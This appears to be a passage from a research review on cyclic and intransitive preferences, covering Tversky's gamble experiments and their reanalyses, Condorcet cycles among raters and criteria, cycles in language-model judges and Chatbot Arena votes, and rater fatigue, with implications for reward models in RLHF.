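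*True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) gives a simple example of answers that are not independent. A person answers the same question twice in each of 20 blocks, choosing A both times in the first eight blocks and B both times in the other twelve. Overall, the person chooses B 60% of the time. If the answers were independent, the two answers in a block would differ 48% of the time, but they never do. The true-and-error model fits these answers perfectly, with one change of preference and an error rate of zero.

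Regenwetter and colleagues tried to make answers independent by separating repeats of a question with other choices. Birnbaum's 2011 reanalysis of their data suggests that this did not work. For 15 of the 18 participants, two rounds of answers were less alike the further apart they were, with a median correlation of −0.58. Independent answers would be equally alike at any distance. In *Reply*, a response from Regenwetter's side, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) argued that the false-alarm rate of Birnbaum's later tests of independence was unknown, and that the tests' results did not replicate within participants. Birnbaum rejected both points and later ran a larger experiment, in which 22 people answered each question twice in each of 30 sessions. For 21 of them, reversals were more common between sessions that were further apart, and the trend was statistically significant for all but seven.

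Together, these data make it hard to defend the assumption that answers are fully independent. They do not establish that the true-and-error model is right, because its assumptions can also fail. If raters repeat answers from memory, the estimated error rate, e, will be too low, and a cycle caused by error could look like a true preference. Birnbaum reports simulations in which the test for cycles was still correct when preferences changed within a session or errors were not independent, but these covered only specific kinds of failure.

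Researchers also disagree about how much variation can reasonably be called error. Regenwetter and colleagues find error an unsatisfying explanation when people choose each option about half the time, because the error rate would have to approach 50%. Birnbaum replies that a model without errors is too strict. For example, a person who lifts a 100-gram gold coin and a 105-gram one will judge the lighter coin heavier about 20% of the time, without preferring less gold. *Intransitive preferences or choice errors*, a 2020 reply to Birnbaum, accepts that the true-and-error model is logically coherent but notes that not everyone considers it uniquely suited to testing transitivity.

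### What data do the tests require?

All of these tests need far more answers per question than reward learning does. Regenwetter and colleagues asked each person about every pair in three sets of five gambles 20 times, which came to 818 choices per person with practice questions and fillers. In simulations with 20 answers per pair, their test detected 77% of violations of the mixture model. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the same test to choices by people with brain injuries, using 15 answers per pair. Birnbaum's 30-session experiment collected 60 answers to each question from each person.

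Researchers need fewer answers from each person if they only want to know about a group. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) used data from 100 people who had answered each question twice. This is enough to estimate what share of the group has a cyclic preference, but not to identify with any confidence which people have one. Song and colleagues avoid repeated questions when they test language models because they can read the probability of each choice directly from the model's output, which is impossible with human raters.

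Ordinary RLHF datasets lack several things the tests need. Rankings like those behind InstructGPT cannot contain a cycle. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt contains no triples. Even with three or more responses, the same rater has to label all three pairs in a triple. If each pair has an independent 10% chance of going to a particular rater, that rater will see all three pairs in only one triple out of 1,000. Most importantly, raters seldom label the same pair twice, so e cannot be estimated. Labels from several raters can't replace these repeats, because disagreement between people mixes errors with differences in taste.

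Collecting the missing data would take 720 answers from each rater for a single prompt, 20 for each of the 36 pairs among nine responses. Those answers might also be of little use, because a rater who has already compared two essays ten times will probably remember which one they chose. With gambles, a person may not notice seeing the same two again among many similar ones. The group version of the true-and-error test is more practical. If 100 raters compared each pair of three responses twice, their 600 labels could be used to estimate how many of them had a cyclic preference, though only for that one prompt.

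## Do individual people have cyclic preferences?

Estimates of how many people have cyclic preferences range from about 1% to 40%. Most of the evidence comes from five gambles that Amos Tversky designed to produce cycles. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) lists seven earlier experiments that had tested for cyclic preferences and found no statistically significant case, so Tversky looked for conditions that would cause them.

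Each gamble pays its prize with the chance shown, and otherwise nothing:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

### Two routes to a cycle

Tversky based the gambles on a rule called the lexicographic semiorder. A person using it compares two options on the most important attribute and picks the better one if the difference is large enough. Otherwise, the person treats the options as tied on that attribute and decides on the next one. For example, an employer might hire the applicant who scores higher on an intelligence test, but choose the more experienced applicant if the scores differ by three points or less, because the test is imperfect.

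Suppose someone cares most about the chance of winning but ignores differences of up to 2/24. The chances for A and C differ by 2/24, so this person picks A for its larger prize, and picks C over E for the same reason. But the chances for A and E differ by 4/24, so the person picks E over A for its better chance of winning, which completes the cycle.

*Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2020) works out how the cycles depend on the cut-off. If a person ignores only differences of 1/24, any three neighbouring gambles form a cycle. If they ignore differences of up to 3/24, the better chance decides only the choice between A and E. People who ignore no difference always take the better chance, and people who ignore every difference always take the larger prize, so neither group has cycles.

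The semiorder throws information away, but cycles don't depend on that. In what Tversky called the additive difference model, a person compares prize with prize and chance with chance, gives each difference some number of points, and adds up the points for and against. In symbols, the person prefers x to y when

φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + φ₂(u₂(x) − u₂(y)) > 0

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of an option on the two attributes, and φ₁ and φ₂ are the curves that turn differences into points. Suppose a prize difference earns 3 points per step in the list of gambles, while a difference in chance earns the square of the number of steps:

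| Steps apart | Points for the larger prize | Points for the better chance | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Larger prize |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | Larger prize |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | Tie |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | Better chance |

This person prefers A to C and C to E, each pair being two steps apart, but prefers E to A, which are four steps apart. The person considers both attributes in every choice. The cycle arises because they give disproportionate weight to large differences in chance.

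Tversky proved that with three or more attributes, comparing options attribute by attribute rules out cycles only if every difference counts in proportion to its size. With two attributes, the curves relating the size of a difference to how much it counts need only have the same shape, apart from a change of unit. When every difference counts in proportion to its size, one can add up each option's points separately to get a single score, as a reward model assumes. A person who compares options attribute by attribute therefore fits that assumption only in a special case.

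### Tversky's lottery experiment

Tversky showed each gamble on a card, with the prize written as a number and the chance of winning shown as the black part of a wheel. This made small differences in chance hard to see and stopped people from calculating expected value. At the end of each session, participants played one of the gambles they had chosen, and their winnings were their only pay.

Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test that showed them each of five pairs three times. Eight qualified for the main experiment by preferring the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs and preferring E over A. Over five weekly sessions, they chose between the gambles in each of the ten pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember.

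The majority choices of six of the eight students contained a cycle, and Tversky judged the result statistically significant for five. One student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but chose E over A 85% of the time. Another student said they took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

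Tversky argued that selecting participants was irrelevant to whether any one of them was intransitive, and he was right, because the main experiment used new choices. But the selection does affect any estimate of how common such people are. The five intransitive students were 63% of the eight selected but only 28% of the original 18. Even the lower figure assumes that the ten students who did not qualify, and so were never tested in the main experiment, would all have chosen transitively. The preliminary test was also lenient, since a student who answered at random would have qualified about 16% of the time.

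### Why do analyses of the same eight people disagree?

Several teams have reanalysed the eight students' choices, most recently Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues in *Violations of transitive preference* (2024). Earlier reanalyses are by Iverson and Falmagne (1985), Regenwetter and colleagues (2011), and Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (2014). The table shows how many of the eight students each team found to violate weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality. Weak stochastic transitivity rules out cycles in majority choices, and any mixture of transitive orders must satisfy the triangle inequality.

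| Analysis | Violate weak stochastic transitivity | Violate the triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|
| Tversky | 5 | Not tested |
| Iverson and Falmagne | 1 | Not tested |
| Regenwetter and colleagues | Not tested | 1, and another exactly at the 5% threshold |
| Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober (Bayesian) | 6 | 3 |
| Ranyard and colleagues (significance test) | 3 | Not recalculated |

The first disagreement was about Tversky's significance test. He measured how much worse the data fitted when majority choices had to be transitive, and compared the result with a standard chi-square distribution. That distribution does not apply because the closest transitive fit lies on the edge of what transitivity allows, with some choice probabilities at exactly one half. Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this, and only one of the five significant results remained significant. Their correction was conservative,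 and Ranyard and colleagues found three significant results with a more accurate method.

Regenwetter and colleagues asked instead whether each student could have been switching between transitive orders. The student who chose E over A 85% of the time broke six of the 20 triangle inequalities, but the largest excess was only 0.15. With 20 answers per pair, an excess this large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). They argued that one clear violation among 18 people is about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce.

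Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are under two models, averaging over all the choice probabilities that each model allows. A significance test checks only whether some mixture of transitive orders could plausibly have produced the data. Some mixture could plausibly have produced this student's choices, but most predict them badly. On average, the choices are ten times as probable under a model that allows any choice probabilities as under the mixture model. So the same percentages can pass a significance test of transitivity and still count as evidence against it.

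### Repeating the experiment without selection

Regenwetter and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students. They used three sets of gambles: Tversky's with updated prizes, one in which all five gambles had the same average winnings, and one with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Only two of the 54 data sets violated the triangle inequality significantly, fewer than the 2.7 that a 5% false-alarm rate would allow. But both came from one person's choices in the two cash sets, and both were significant at the 1% level. Two unrelated false alarms at that level would be unlikely to fall on one person, so this participant may well be a real exception.

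Ranyard and colleagues pooled Tversky's data with four replications, including this one, for 90 people in all. They compared models that produce cycles with several that do not. For 41 people, the best-supported model was one in which majority choices form a cycle. In the three samples that did not select participants, the figure was 31 of 77, or 40%. The rate ranged from 4 of 18 in Regenwetter's sample to 16 of 30 in another.

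Their main model is a simplified additive difference model. The log odds of choosing the larger prize change by a fixed amount for each step between the gambles. For the student in the example above, the best fit was

log odds = 2.52 − 0.98 × steps

This gives an 82% probability of choosing the larger prize at one step, 64% at two, 40% at three and 20% at four. The student's actual averages were 81%, 65%, 43% and 15%. The formula uses the same logistic function as the Bradley-Terry model, but no set of Bradley-Terry scores could reproduce its probabilities, because its majority choices form a cycle.

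This model fitted better than a threshold rule for 31 of the 41 people and worse for four. So the semiorder, which Tversky had in mind when choosing the gambles, seems to be the less common cause of cycles. This evidence is indirect, because a threshold that varied between choices would also make the percentages change gradually.

For 26 of the 41 people, the best-supported model also broke the triangle inequality, which cannot happen if someone is only switching between transitive orders. Random errors can break the inequality, but they push percentages towards 50%, and when the majority choices among three gambles form a cycle, that push makes the inequality easier to satisfy. So if three gambles form a cycle and also break the inequality, a mixture of transitive orders with one error rate per question cannot be the explanation, although an unlucky sample could be. In the raw percentages,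 99 of the 900 triples did both.

The pattern also carried over between sets of choices. In four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues used people's answers in one set to predict who would show cycles in another. A model with cycles had strong support for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show them, but for only five of the other 31. In one of the studies, the predictions came from choices the same people had made under time pressure. Pure noise would not produce this consistency, although a stable habit of switching between orders might.

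Another reason for caution about the 40% is that a Bayes factor favors models that make specific predictions that fit the data. The simplified additive difference model makes very specific predictions from just two numbers, while the general model of changing transitive preferences allows a huge range of data and is penalized for that flexibility. Ranyard and colleagues did not test a transitive model with an equally specific rule for how preferences change.

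### Very few cycles when answers must repeat

Birnbaum and co-workers look for complete patterns of answers that a person repeats, and they find far fewer cycles. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, and a version with prizes 100 times as large to another 327. Each student answered every pair twice. In the first group, five students gave the predicted cycle among gambles A, C and E both times, and another five repeated the opposite cycle. In the second group, one student repeated the predicted cycle and another repeated the opposite one.

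The true-and-error model estimates from these repeats that about 5% of the first group and 1% of the second had truly cyclic preferences. The model's fit was imperfect, partly because some students were much noisier than others. When the researchers divided the first group into more and less reliable students, whose error rates differed by a factor of about eight, the fit became acceptable and the estimate fell to 3%.

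Most students in both groups preferred the better chance of winning. Even by Tversky's lenient screening rule, only 8% of one group and 9% of the other looked intransitive, compared with 33% to 52% in earlier studies. One difference was that Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave the chances as numbers. In a second experiment, they used pie charts. Cycles were slightly more common when the charts had no numbers beside them, but still rare.

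In three experiments, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, had 136 students choose between gambles from three sets of five. Some students answered each question up to 40 times. The researchers looked for each student's most common pattern of answers and checked that it stayed the same when the gambles swapped places on the screen. Of the 333 patterns that passed this check, seven (2%) were cyclic, and these came from six people.

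At least one of the six is hard to dismiss. This student gave the same cyclic pattern in both presentation orders in seven of 15 blocks of questions. Even if the student had switched freely among transitive preferences and made random errors, the chance of this result would have been about 0.3%. But the student's answers to another set of gambles did not fit the same semiorder. Only one person in the whole study had cycles in two sets that a single semiorder could explain, and that person's other choices contradicted every version of the rule. Birnbaum (2010) likewise found few people whose choices were compatible with any lexicographic semiorder.

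Birnbaum and Bahra also found that a person's preferences could reverse completely during the study. One student finished the first day with 60 answers that fitted three transitive orders perfectly, and a week later gave the opposite answer to all 60 questions. Across the three experiments, the researchers counted 410 pairs of blocks between which a participant reversed all 20 answers to a set. Like Birnbaum's 30-session experiment, these reversals count against tests that treat repeated answers as independent, including Regenwetter's and Ranyard's.

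People might also produce cycles by using different rules for easy and hard comparisons. Birnbaum, Navarro-Martinez and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Risky Decision Making*, using gambles in which one option was at least as good as the other in every respect. In earlier experiments, about 70% of students chose the worse option when the gambles were complicated enough to hide this. If people spotted the better option in two simple comparisons but missed it in the complicated one, their choices would form a cycle. Some answers did form cycles, but after allowing for errors, the researchers found that very few participants, if any, had a true cyclic preference. Participants also chose the worse option less often as the study went on.

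The gap between 2% and 40% probably has several causes. Birnbaum and Bahra count a person as intransitive only if a full cycle is that person's most common pattern. Ranyard and colleagues count anyone whose choice percentages are best described by a model with a cycle in it. The studies also used different students and gambles. We can be fairly confident that a few people have stable cycles with gambles of this kind. To conclude that a third or more do, we would have to trust choice percentages from people whose preferences may have been changing.

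### Cycles in choices between applicants and between health states

In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants, whose profiles showed scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Of 36 students, 15 qualified in a preliminary session, and Tversky then spaced new profiles to suit each student's apparent cut-off. About 31% of triples were cyclic, compared with the 20% that the best transitive account predicted and the 25% that coin tosses would give. The instructions may have encouraged cyclic choices, because they told the students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which is close to a description of the semiorder. None of the students realised that their choices had been intransitive, and a few firmly denied it.

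Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, asked 98 economics students to choose between health states from two sets of three. The states differed in the risk of immediate death, the number of further years of life and the number of days a week with migraine. The researchers split each set between the beginning and end of a class so that students could not check their answers for consistency.

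Six students (6%) gave a cycle in the first set and eight (8%) in the second. Each student answered each question only once, so errors could account for all of these cycles. People with fixed rankings would produce cycles at these rates if they answered 7% to 9% of questions wrongly. Schmidt and Stolpe had chosen the options so that anyone who always picked the one that was better on two of the three attributes would give a particular cycle. Only one student in the first set and two in the second gave that cycle.

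### From gambles to texts and robot motions

None of these experiments asked people to compare texts or robot motions, so their rates of cycles can't be assumed to hold for preference labels. Tversky wrote that his experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. Ranyard and colleagues do not claim that their simplified model extends beyond this lottery task.

Small changes to the gambles also reduced the number of likely cycles. Tversky gave 36 new students three versions of the screening test. With the original gambles, 13 students met the criterion for a likely cycle, compared with six when the steps in the chance of winning were twice as large and eight when the steps in the prize were smaller. The original set produces cycles because any gain in the chance of winning or the prize comes with a loss in the other, and because small differences in one of the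 two are hard to judge.

Responses sampled from a language model are not selected to produce cyclic preferences. One answer is often both more accurate and clearer than another, so comparing them attribute by attribute leads to the same choice as giving each a single score. Cycles become more plausible when responses are close in overall quality but differ in their strengths. Suppose there are three answers, each slightly more detailed and slightly less accurate than the one before. A rater who overlooks small differences in accuracy would prefer the more detailed answer in each neighbouring pair, but might notice the errors when comparing the last answer with the first, and prefer the first. Clips of a walking robot could produce a similar cycle if each gait were a little faster and a little less steady than the previous one.

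The way a rater sees the options may matter too. Tversky expected people to judge each option as a whole when they see the options one at a time, and to compare differences when they see the attributes one at a time. His example was an election campaign, in which candidates can either present their whole programmes in turn or debate issue by issue. By this reasoning, a rater who reads one long answer and then another is more likely to form a separate opinion of each, and preferences based on separate opinions can't form a cycle. A form that asks which answer is more accurate, then which is clearer, and then which is better overall would encourage raters to compare differences, which can produce a cycle.

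## When does pooling raters or criteria produce cycles?

Reward models learn from the pooled labels of many people, and those labels can form a cycle even if every rater has a consistent ranking. By majority vote, the group can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, trace the idea to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections.

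### Three consistent raters, one cyclic majority

Condorcet's example needs only three raters and three answers. Their rankings, best first, are:

- Rater 1: A, B, C
- Rater 2: B, C, A
- Rater 3: C, A, B

Raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle. The percentages are the same as for the advisor who chose a meeting place by where she was teaching, but here they come from three people instead of three days.

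The three groups need not be the same size. If 40% of raters have the first ranking and 30% have each of the other two, majorities of 70%, 70% and 60% still form a cycle. The cycle disappears once more than half of the raters share one ranking, because their votes then decide every comparison.

If every rater is consistent, the group is a mixture of transitive orders, and the triangle inequality limits how strong such a cycle can be. The three majorities cannot add up to more than 200%, so if all three were 70%, some raters must have cyclic preferences of their own.

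Majority preferences can form a cycle only if raters disagree about at least two qualities. Suppose raters differ only in how long they think an answer should be, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal. Given a short, a medium and a long answer, nobody ranks the medium one last. The short answer therefore beats the medium one only if more than half of the raters rank them short, medium, long. When a majority shares the same ranking, there is no cycle. The same reasoning applies if the long answer beats the medium one. If neither does, the medium answer wins both of its comparisons, which also rules out a cycle. This matters because Zhang and colleagues found in *Diverging Preferences* that length and level of detail were the most common likely cause of disagreement.

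### One rater, three criteria

A single rater can reproduce Condorcet's example by treating criteria as voters. Suppose a rater would give three answers these marks out of five:

| Answer | Accuracy | Detail | Tone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

Adding up the marks gives a three-way tie. But a rater who reads two answers side by side may choose by whichever difference stands out most. Between A and B that is accuracy, which favours A. Between B and C it is detail, which favours B, and between C and A it is tone, which favours C. The rater has judged each pair by a different criterion and produced a cycle.

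Another rater with the same marks might choose the answer that wins on more criteria. B beats A on detail and tone, A beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats B on accuracy and tone. This is also a cycle, but in the opposite direction. Raising one of A's marks by half a point would break the tie in total marks but leave both cycles in place, so cycles can occur even when one answer has the highest total.

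Cycles of this kind can be much stronger than those that come from pooling consistent raters. Either of these two raters could give the same three answers every time, so all three preferences would be at 100%. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves in general that a majority vote over three criteria can create large cycles in which each option beats the next with a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

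*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built such cycles from real ratings in UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. It looked for three responses to the same prompt that would form a cycle if each pair were judged on a suitably chosen criterion, and collected four sets of 216 to 363 examples. Because the criterion for each pair was chosen to produce a cycle, these counts do not measure how often a person would switch criteria in that way.

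*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports a search for cycles among language models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The "voters" were measurements such as accuracy, running time and length of output, taken three at a time. At least one cycle appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects. This number is high partly because six measurements give 20 possible sets of three voters, and a subject was counted if any set produced a cycle.

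### How likely is a cycle in theory?

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that when no pair is tied, a set of scores can order every pair as the majority does if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. The Bradley-Terry model requires more, because its scores must also match the percentage who prefer each option. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

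Three responses can be ranked in six ways, and a population is described by the share of people who hold each ranking. When these six shares were drawn at random, with every possible mix equally likely, about 6% of the mixes produced a cycle.

A small panel gives a similar number. If three raters each pick one of the six rankings at random, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely outcomes. A cycle occurs only if the raters pick the three rankings in Condorcet's example, one each, or the three that produce the opposite cycle. Each set of three rankings can be divided among the raters in six ways, so 12 of the 216 outcomes, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

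The chance of finding a cycle somewhere rises quickly with the number of responses, because the number of triples does. Nine responses contain 84 triples, so three raters who ranked them at random would produce 4.7 cyclic triples on average. For n responses and at least three raters, Liu and colleagues prove that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The reason is easy to see for three raters. Divide 300 responses into 100 separate triples. Each has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, independently of the rest, so the chance that at least one is cyclic is already above 99%, before counting the triples that overlap.

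These results rely on the strong assumption that every rater has a strict ranking of all the responses, with no ties and no cycles of their own. The simplest version, called impartial culture, also assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Two raters would then agree on a pair only 50% of the time, whereas agreement in early language-model projects was about 72% to 77%.

Liu and colleagues also prove the result for a less uniform model, named after the psychologist Duncan Luce. Each response has a positive weight λ within fixed limits. A rater fills first place by drawing a response with probability proportional to its weight, then fills second place from the rest in the same way, and so on. The constants now depend on the number of raters and the limits on the weights.

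In this model, the share of the whole population that prefers A to B is λ_A/(λ_A + λ_B). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of each weight as the score, so the population's majorities cannot form a cycle. Cycles appear because a panel of fixed size is only a sample of the population, and many responses become nearly tied as their number grows within fixed limits of quality. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, adding raters would eventually remove the cycles. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models cannot fully capture human preferences, but their theorem is about the votes of small panels and does not show that most populations have cyclic majorities.

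The 6% figure is the share of possible mixes of rankings in a whole population that produce a cycle, not the share of prompts. Real mixes are unlikely to be spread evenly over these possibilities. When one answer is plainly wrong, nearly everyone ranks it last, so a cycle among the three is impossible. On a contested political or aesthetic question, the true rate could be higher or lower than 6%, and finding out which requires data.

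### Cycles in human votes on language models

A cycle appears in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) covers 33,000 of the site's conversations, involving 20 models, and reports the cycle among three of the lower-ranked models: gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm-6b. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that the same three models violate weak stochastic transitivity. One model in that paper's selection still beat all the others, so the cycle does not affect which model comes first.

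This is weak evidence of cyclic preferences. Twenty models form 190 pairs, with an average of about 170 votes per pair, including ties. With that many votes, two equally good models could easily finish at 54% to 46% by chance. The models also form 1,140 triples, and a cycle could turn up in any of them.

We could infer little about the responses to any one prompt even from a cycle that was not due to chance. Arena votes pool different people, prompts and outputs, and pooling outputs alone can create a cycle. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), outputs are numbered 1 to 9 and everyone prefers higher numbers. One model produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. The first model beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

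Rates for individual raters are much harder to find. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. The closest measurement is for paintings rather than model outputs. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, 15 experts on Chinese painting each compared pairs drawn from 50 works, and the share of intransitive triples ranged from 0.10% to 4.47% across experts.

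Random error could account for all of this. The experts judged 30 pairs twice and gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. If random error were constant across pairs, the expected share of cycles would be half the reversal rate, or about 3% to 11%. The experts' cycle rates were lower, which makes sense if most of their errors occurred on close pairs, where an error tends to swap two neighbours in the ranking instead of creating a cycle. The comparison is rough because the experts could also call a tie. They had little opportunity to switch criteria in most of the comparisons, because the study asked about brushwork, colour, composition and artistic conception separately, as well as overall quality.

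### Why preference datasets hide cycles

Even datasets with more than two responses per prompt may not reveal one rater's cycles, because different raters may label different pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026) compared four ways of placing an advertisement in a chatbot's reply and collected labels for all six pairs, but divided the pairs among 12 people. A cycle in such labels might come from one person's preferences, from errors, or from disagreement between raters. If each pair were labelled by a randomly chosen member of Condorcet's trio, the labels would form a cycle a third of the time, as would the advisor's answers if each question were asked on a random day.

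Rankings like InstructGPT's, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists as an input format, cannot show a cycle in one person's preferences. If someone ranks the answers A, B, C but would choose C over A in a direct comparison, the label for A over C contradicts that choice, and nothing in the data distinguishes that label from the other two. When several raters rank the same responses, their majority preferences can still form a cycle, but a dataset with one ranking per prompt cannot show it.

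Labels derived from scores have the same limitation. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million human preference labels for long answers and draws heavily on posts from Reddit and Stack Exchange. For these posts, one reply counts as preferred to another if it has a higher score despite being written later. Each reply has a single score, so these labels cannot form a cycle even if the voters' preferences did.

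### Cycles when language models do the rating

Language models are easier to test because researchers can ask one model about every pair. Jahan and colleagues found transitivity violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Pokharel and colleagues, reviewing other work, report that cycles are common, especially with weaker models and among options of similar quality.

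Some published rates look far higher because they measure something else. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max, which is the share of responses that belong to a group linked by cycles. If a model ranked seven responses consistently except for preferring the last to the first, all seven would count, although only five of the 35 triples would be cyclic.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a language model's inconsistencies could come from several coherent orders, as in Condorcet's example. They had seven models compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, with 50 items per task. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, with some random answers added. In most cases, the mixture predicted unseen pairs at least as well as a single ranking did.

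The mixture does not explain all of the inconsistency. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, it settled on one ranking, although tests had found more inconsistency than a single ranking allows in nearly all 28. Those tests used strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A is preferred to B and B to C, the preference for A over C is at least as strong as each of the other two. A model can violate this without having any cycles. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

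They applied the same method to human votes on whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an unavoidable crash, and attributed 59% of the votes to a ranking that mostly protects children and pregnant women, 26% to one that favours people of high status, such as doctors and executives, and 15% to a third. People disagree about whom to spare, but if every vote followed its ranking exactly, the 59% would decide the majority on every pair, so there would be no cycle.

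## Do people judge worse the longer they work?

The error models described so far mostly give a rater one error rate for the whole session. But a rater who compares answers for hours may become bored and careless, or may improve with practice.

Most of the evidence on this question comes from choice experiments, surveys that economists use to find out how people trade one thing against another. In a transport survey, people might choose between a slow, cheap train and a fast, expensive one, then repeat the choice up to 16 times with different fares and journey times.

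### Giving each position its own scale

To look for fatigue, researchers estimate a separate scale for each position t in the sequence:

P(A over B at position t) = σ(β_t(r_A − r_B))

The scores r_A and r_B depend on attributes such as fare and travel time, and each attribute has the same weight at every position. Researchers set the scale β_t to 1 at one position, usually the first, and estimate the others relative to it. If β_t falls along the sequence, choices are becoming more random, which suggests fatigue or boredom, though the data can't distinguish the two. If β_t rises, people are probably learning how to do the task. Researchers then use a likelihood ratio test to check whether the extra scales improve the fit more than chance would.

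Estimating β itself would require calibration questions, but this method needs only the ratio between the scales at two positions, which can be estimated because the same attributes appear at both.

The order of the questions has to be random. If everyone answers them in the same order and the last few are confusing, β_t will fall even if nobody is tired. Random order spreads each question over all positions. RLHF projects can break this condition by accident. In the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, new clips came from an improving policy, so later comparisons may have been harder or easier than earlier ones for reasons unrelated to the rater.

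### A steep decline in one Dutch survey

The standard reference for fatigue in choice experiments is *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue* (Bradley and Daly, 1994). Bradley and Daly analysed a survey for Dutch Railways in which 243 people chose between train services that differed in fare, travel time, number of transfers and comfort. Each person made 10 to 16 choices, which came in random order after an easy first question.

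The scale fell almost steadily. Relative to a value of 1 for the second and third choices, it was 0.76 for the fourth and fifth, 0.57 for the tenth and eleventh, and about 0.35 from the twelfth onwards. If people picked the better option in a pair 90% of the time at the start, they would pick it 78% of the time by the tenth choice and about 68% by the end.

Bradley and Daly checked whether their method could have produced the decline by itself. They replaced the real answers with simulated ones that had the same amount of random error at every position, and the decline disappeared. Fatigue also seemed to add only noise, since the value that people placed on an hour of travel time barely changed. It was 11.60 guilders without the separate scales and between 11.24 and 11.56 with them. Bradley and Daly advised against asking for more than about ten comparisons in one experiment.

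The way the survey chose its pairs may also explain the result. Each person saw pairs drawn from nine train services, and the questions stopped once the software could work out the person's full ranking by assuming transitivity. Nine services form 36 pairs, and the software left out more than half of them. An earlier version of the paper, *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis* (Bradley and Daly, 1992), says that after the first question the software showed no pair in which one service was clearly better. If it also skipped pairs whose answers followed from earlier ones, the late questions would mostly have been between services that the person liked about equally. Choices between those would look random even if the person were fully alert. The simulation could not have revealed this, because it put new answers into the same pairs. Also, only the people whose rankings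 took longest to work out reached the fifteenth choice.

The same article also analysed rankings, which are the source of data like InstructGPT's. About 300 bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service by placing cards along a metre stick. Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a series of choices, with the first card chosen over all the others, then the second over those that remained. In three experiments, the scale fell from 1 for the first of these choices to between 0.19 and 0.24 for the last. This may not be fatigue, since people could place the cards in any order and may have cared less about the bottom of the list. But if raters treat responses the same way, the noisiest of the 36 pairwise labels from a ranking of nine are those that compare the worst responses.

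### No general decline in later surveys

Daly later helped to test whether the result held elsewhere. Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012), in *Not bored yet*, estimated scales by position in nine samples from five surveys, all with random question order. Eight of the samples are shown here, with the scale at the first choice set to 1:

| Survey sample | People | Choices each | Scale halfway | Scale at last choice |
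|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta toll road, sample 1 | 1,563 | 8 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 2 | 1,146 | 8 | 1.07 | 1.17 |
| Atlanta toll road, sample 3 | 1,110 | 8 | 1.05 | 1.23 |
| British rail cost and safety | 397 | 15 | 1.40 | 1.61 |
| Danish commuters | 472 | 8 | 2.06 | 1.21 |
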